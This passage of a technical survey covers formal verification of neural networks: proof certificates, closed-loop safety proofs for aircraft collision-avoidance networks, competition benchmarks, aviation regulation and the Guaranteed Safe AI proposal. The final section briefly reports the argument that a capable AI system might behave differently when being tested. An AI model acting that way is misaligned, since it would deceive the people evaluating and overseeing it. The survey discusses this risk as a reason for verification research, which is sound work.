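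The first two cases rely on the fact that neither ReLU can output more than 2, which also needs a proof. Equation 1 shows that z₁ is at most 2, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 outputs at most 2. The certificate stores such steps as lemmas, each with its own vector and the rule for deriving one limit from the other.

A run produces a tree of cases that mirrors the verifier's search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the checker goes through this tree and confirms that each split is correct and that the case at the end of every branch is impossible. If all the checks succeed, the property holds, even if the solver that produced the certificate has bugs.

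On the ACAS Xu networks, writing certificates worked in almost all cases and increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. Checking a certificate usually took much less time than the original verification.

Certificate size may be a bigger obstacle. An ACAS Xu network has at least 305 equations, one for each ReLU input and each output. An average Reluplex proof of property 1 has about 37,000 splits, so its certificate would contain about 11 million multipliers. At eight bytes each, they would take up about 90 megabytes, not counting any lemmas.

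Certificates can also help the search itself. *PICID* (2025) uses them to find small groups of conflicting splits, like those that Planet looks for.

The checker is also a program, but it is much smaller than the verifier, so proving it correct is more realistic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker written in Imandra, a theorem prover that supports exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds machine-checked proofs of the part of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on.

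Isac and colleagues' method works only for simplex-based solvers and piecewise-linear activation functions, which excludes many verifiers and networks. Two later projects broaden its scope. Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, certify proofs in which the verifier first replaces the network with a simpler one. They give one proof that the simpler network meets the property and another that it is a valid substitute for the original. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, define a proof format, based on the tree of active and inactive ReLUs, that different verifiers can write.

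The competition's organisers would eventually like to require a certificate for every claimed proof, which would expose false proofs even when no tool can find a counterexample. But these certificates describe the network in exact arithmetic, so they do not rule out the failures Jia and Rinard found when a computer runs the network with rounding.

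## From a proved network to a safe system, 2018 to 2026

A verifier's proof, even if correct, covers only what the network outputs for a stated set of inputs. Whether two aircraft stay apart, or a camera system recognises what is in front of it, also depends on conditions outside the network.

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single decision. The system makes a new decision every second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the distances and angles that the network receives as its next inputs. A controller and the system it steers form a closed loop, in which each affects the other over time. A network can satisfy all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of advisories that no property forbids.

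### Following every possible flight

A closed-loop proof has to follow all possible encounters at once. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this by dividing the possible states of an encounter into small boxes, called cells. Their method has five steps:

1. Start with the set R₀, which contains every cell in which an encounter can begin.
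2. For each cell in the current set, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere in that cell.
3. For each of these advisories, use the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, starting from any point in the cell.
4. Collect all the cells that overlap with these regions. They form the next set, R₁.
5. If R₁ contains a near mid-air collision, meaning less than 500 feet of horizontal and 100 feet of vertical separation, stop without a proof. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

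If a new set is the same as the one before it, repeating the steps changes nothing, so the proof holds for flights of any length.

The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with every step. Suppose that cells are 10 feet high, that the intruder is 0 to 10 feet above the aircraft, and that the gap widens by exactly 5 feet per second. After one second the true range is 5 to 15 feet. This overlaps two cells, so the method records 0 to 20 feet. For the next second it calculates 5 to 25 feet and records 0 to 30. After ten seconds the true range is 50 to 60 feet and the recorded one is 0 to 110. The lower limit is still 0, so the method cannot show that the aircraft are separating. Cells 5 feet high would give the exact answer in this example, but halving the cell size in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by two for each dimension.

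The network adds another error. If it advises a climb in one corner of a cell and a descent in another, the method has to allow both everywhere in the cell. Boxes also lose the connection between variables, as intervals do inside a network. A pilot who climbs harder ends the second both higher and climbing faster, but a box combines the greatest height with the slowest climb. Julian and Kochenderfer recovered part of this connection with some algebra. If h is the intruder's relative altitude, v the aircraft's climb rate and a its acceleration, then for an intruder in level flight the values one second later are

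h′ = h − v − ½a and v′ = v + a

Adding twice the first equation to the second gives 2h′ + v′ = 2h − v. The unknown acceleration cancels, so this combination has tighter limits than h′ and v′ have separately.

### Proofs that depend on the pilot

Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems. VerticalCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS tells the pilot to turn.

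The VerticalCAS proof used 653,600 cells and covered only intruders in level flight. The verifier ReluVal needed about five and a half hours of processor time to find the possible advisories. If pilots respond exactly as expected, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The reachable sets stopped changing 29 seconds later, still without a near collision, so the proof covers all later times.

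The proof held when pilots could accelerate up to 5 feet per second squared more or less than expected, although the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet. At 6 feet per second squared, the separation fell to 12 feet and the proof failed. It also failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. If the network advised a descent while the pilot was still climbing under an older advisory, it could respond to the climb by reversing its advice, and this could happen repeatedly. Adding a rule outside the network to block a second reversal restored the proof.

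HorizontalCAS took much more work to analyze, requiring 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and proved that the two aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart. When turn rates were even slightly uncertain, the analysis could not rule out a near collision. They retrained the networks to give more alerts, and the new networks tolerated an uncertainty of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when position measurements might be off by 5%, or when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

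A proof may fail for a safe system because the sets were enlarged. The method also ignores probability, so an intruder that makes exactly the wrong turn every second counts as much as an ordinary one. If the intruder is at least as fast and agile as the aircraft, it can chase the aircraft, and no controller can be proved safe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives probabilistic guarantees instead.

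### Flights that end in a near collision

Bak and Tran examined the original 45 ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. They made two changes to the usual method.

They rounded the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to the network. All states that round to the same grid point then get the same advisory, and running the network once reveals it. This replaces verification with a large number of ordinary runs and works for a network of any size or design.

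They also searched backwards from every possible near collision. Each step goes back one second, computes the states that could have led to the near collision, and keeps only those in which the network gives the necessary advisory. If no states remain, that near collision cannot happen. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete flight from a normal start to a near collision. Under a constant turn rate, the motion over one second is linear and reversible, so the sets are exact for the rounded system and do not grow as Julian and Kochenderfer's do.

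The assumptions made the networks' task easier. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. A failure under these conditions therefore comes from the system itself, not its surroundings.

Bak and Tran divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, and the search usually found an unsafe flight in less than a minute. They then replayed such flights with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

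The system itself causes the most troubling encounter. The aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second, and an intruder at the same altitude is approaching from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second. The starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give imply that the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. The network advises flying straight for the first seven seconds, then advises a weak right turn while the intruder is still more than 54,000 feet away. Over the next 54 seconds the aircraft turns almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the distance between them shrinks to 254 feet.

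Reluplex had proved that the network ordering this turn satisfies property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" for distant intruders. The encounter meets the property's conditions on distance and direction, but not its narrow limits on heading. Within those limits, an intruder behind the aircraft is flying away from it, so the proof, though correct, does not cover intruders approaching from behind.

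In another encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to avoid it. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. A third flight lasts 159 seconds and goes wrong near the end, when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. The direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved, and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input is the likely cause.

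Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They succeeded in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, not to the original networks. When they tried speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another near collision, at 964, which also occurred with the original networks.

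Random simulation would have revealed the problem but not its extent. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. None of the 150 million simulations produced a near collision with the aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was only 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters.

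These faults concern the early prototype, not the published ACAS Xu standard.

### Choosing a property that implies safety

Properties of single decisions can guarantee a safe flight if they are derived from the physics. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) do this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in which states.

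A car that is closing in on the car ahead at speed v and can brake at a rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to lose that speed, so it is safe as long as the gap is larger than this braking distance. An action is acceptable if the gap will stay larger than the braking distance until the next decision. A controller that starts in a safe state and always chooses acceptable actions never crashes, however long the trip. The proof of this involves only the car and the rule, not the network. It remains to prove a property of the network alone, that it chooses an acceptable action in every safe state.

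Ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the v² term directly, and the conditions for aircraft are far more complicated than those for the car. Teuber and colleagues replace the curves with straight pieces, give the resulting linear problems to the verifier nnenum, and check every counterexample region against the exact curves. For aircraft, their method needed about 19,000 separate problems, whereas simply expanding the logical formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

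Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS-type networks with 270 ReLUs, using an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. They assumed that the intruder was in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. The system has a separate network for each previous advisory. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe for unlimited time. The other six were not, and the method listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failure for each. In one example, the pilot has just been told to climb, the network then advises a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the researchers allowed intruders that climb or descend, they found failures even in the two networks that had passed.

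Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS is compatible with this. They used smaller networks and followed encounters from the moment the system begins to issue alerts. Teuber and colleagues require a safe choice in every state from which safety is still possible, including states that a flight under the network's own control might never reach. This stricter test also covers encounters that begin late, for instance because a sensor missed the intruder.

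### Closed-loop tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The competition does not rank the tools. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops by combining its linear bounds with polynomial approximations of the physical motion.

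The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Result in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | Proved by all four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Small drone | Reach a set altitude and hold it, within 5 seconds | Proved by CORA in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach undecided |
| Robot, ordinary training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 seconds | Proved by CORA in 412 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 135 |
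| Robot, robust training | Same | Proved by all four tools, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Aeroplane | Stay within limits on position and angle for 2 seconds | Violated |
| Pole on a cart | Balance the pole within 8 seconds and hold it for 2 more | Proved by CORA, but only for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Undecided |

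These controllers have fewer than a thousand neurons and are verified over spans of seconds. The verifiers of the previous sections can handle far larger networks in isolation, but here the error from each step carries into the next input. In the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated flights look stable, but its computed set grows until it is too large to be useful. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after halving the range of starting speeds. The pole on a cart is hard to verify partly because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds.

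The training method again made a large difference to verification speed. Of the two robot controllers, CORA verified the one with robust training about 180 times as fast as the one with ordinary training.

Results also depend on how a tool models the control loop. In the pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets its requirement. The tool immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that model the same network does not meet the requirement.

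The VerticalCAS benchmark is much narrower than Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at one of four speeds, and the vertical separation has to stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds. The pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step, but the tools simplify this by always using either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Only the two slower descents pass with the middle acceleration, and only the slowest passes with the other. Even in the cases that fail, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the ten seconds end, so they are not close to colliding.

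Progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools for the same 12 benchmarks. NNV did not return in 2026, and the other four settled essentially the same problems as the year before. The main change was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

### Beyond small changes to pixels

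An aircraft's equations of motion connect the network's inputs to the world. An image classifier has no such equations, and the box of radius ε around a test image is a poor substitute. If a camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, every pixel along a sharp black-and-white edge can change from 0 to 1. The shifted picture then lies outside the box for any ε below 1, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Rain, fog, dusk and slight rotations also change many pixels by large amounts in a coordinated way. The box also contains countless noise patterns that no camera would record.

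Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that rotating or shifting an image is enough to fool classifiers, and that training against small pixel changes does little to prevent this. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned the security argument too, after looking for real situations in which an attacker has to keep the changes imperceptible and finding no convincing one. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter, for example, can crop it, add a border or take a new photograph.

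One reply is to describe the change itself. To prove that a classifier tolerates rotations of up to 10 degrees, a verifier can treat the angle as the input and compute every pixel from it. The property then has one input dimension instead of hundreds, so the verifier can divide the range of angles into small pieces, as DeepPoly's developers did. In 2019 Mislav Balunović and colleagues improved on using a separate interval for each pixel by bounding each pixel with a linear function of the angle, which keeps some of the information about how the pixels change together as the image rotates.

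Camera motion is harder because the picture also depends on how far away each object is. The MetaRoom benchmark, which entered VNN-COMP in 2023, uses three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes. Extra layers in front of the classifier calculate the picture that a camera would take after moving along one axis or turning about one. The property to prove is that the classifier still recognises the object. Unlike robustness to pixel noise, this property describes the physical world, but the benchmark only covers movements far smaller than a millimetre or a degree, and vibration alone could move a robot's camera further.

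No simple formula describes how weather and lighting change an image, so other researchers learn these changes from data. A generative model turns a few numbers into an image, and varying these numbers changes, for example, how blurred or foggy the image looks. Haoze Wu and colleagues (2022) joined such a model to a classifier to form one larger network. The property to prove is that the class stays the same for every setting of the numbers within a box. VNN-COMP's distribution-shift benchmark applies this idea to MNIST digits, and Ladner and colleagues still list it among the benchmarks for 2026. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover snow if the generator never learned what snow looks like.

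Sydney Katz and colleagues used the same idea in 2021 to analyze an image-based controller in closed loop. Their generator produced runway images from a taxiing aircraft's position and heading, and the controller steered by these images. Joining the two networks let the analysis follow the aircraft's position over time. Its conclusions still depended on whether the generated images covered what a real camera would capture.

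Small boxes remain useful as a minimum test. They need no scanner, generator or model of the weather, and every research group can use the same ones. Realistic changes also come with some pixel noise, so a proof that allows for fog but not for noise would be fragile. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a network is fit for use. Neither boxes nor their more realistic replacements cover inputs that nobody has sampled, since each starts from a known image, a scanned room or a generator's training data.

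### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has looked at formal verification as one possible source of evidence. Its 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, summarised in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in aircraft equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake does not directly affect a flight.

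The study checked the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. For example, a benchmark that Collins contributed to VNN-COMP in 2022 requires that small changes in the sensor readings not change the estimate much, and that signs of greater wear not lengthen the predicted life. EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can help meet several of the agency's objectives for machine learning. They did not recommend a particular tool, and named the limited size of networks that tools can handle as an obstacle.

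Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) point out that EASA's guidance supports using formal methods both in managing the training process and in verifying the finished model. Manufacturers can learn from such guidance what evidence might count, but it is not yet binding.

The rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by opening a consultation, NPA 2025-07, on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. At the end of May, the only 2026 consultation listed in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described the 2025 document as a proposal and the newest version of its guidance as "Proposed Issue 03".

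The industry's own standard for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning, and for showing that they are safe, is also late. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE have been working on it since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft.

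Some engineers prefer not to trust the network everywhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a safety net, which stores parts of the original ACAS X table alongside the network. If an input falls into one of the stored boxes, the table supplies the advice, and otherwise the network does. In an earlier study of the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, one such design needed 122 MB for the networks and 162 kB for the pieces of table. The networks and the table agreed in 95.4% of cases.

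The question is then only whether the combined system does what the table would have done. Any fault in the table carries over to the system, and Teuber and colleagues note that earlier research found the original ACAS X design unsafe in some encounters.

### Proofs for general AI systems

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. They argue that testing is not enough for very capable systems, because a rare failure could be catastrophic and a system might behave differently when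 it is being tested. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than absolute, and the world model can allow for what its builders do not know. The proof does not have to cover every neuron of a huge network, since one could instead verify a plan or a program that the AI produces before anyone uses it. They also expect AI to take over much of the work of writing models and proofs.

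Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that the weak point is the model, not the proof. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. For threats such as a new pathogen or the manipulation of people, he argues, nobody has accurate enough models of biology or human behaviour, or could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. AI that writes proofs faster would not provide those measurements. The aircraft research supports part of this objection on a very small scale. Its world models need only a handful of numbers and well-understood physics, yet the proof for VerticalCAS no longer held when a pilot reacted three seconds late. Julian and Kochenderfer could repair the proof because they knew which delay to add to the model.
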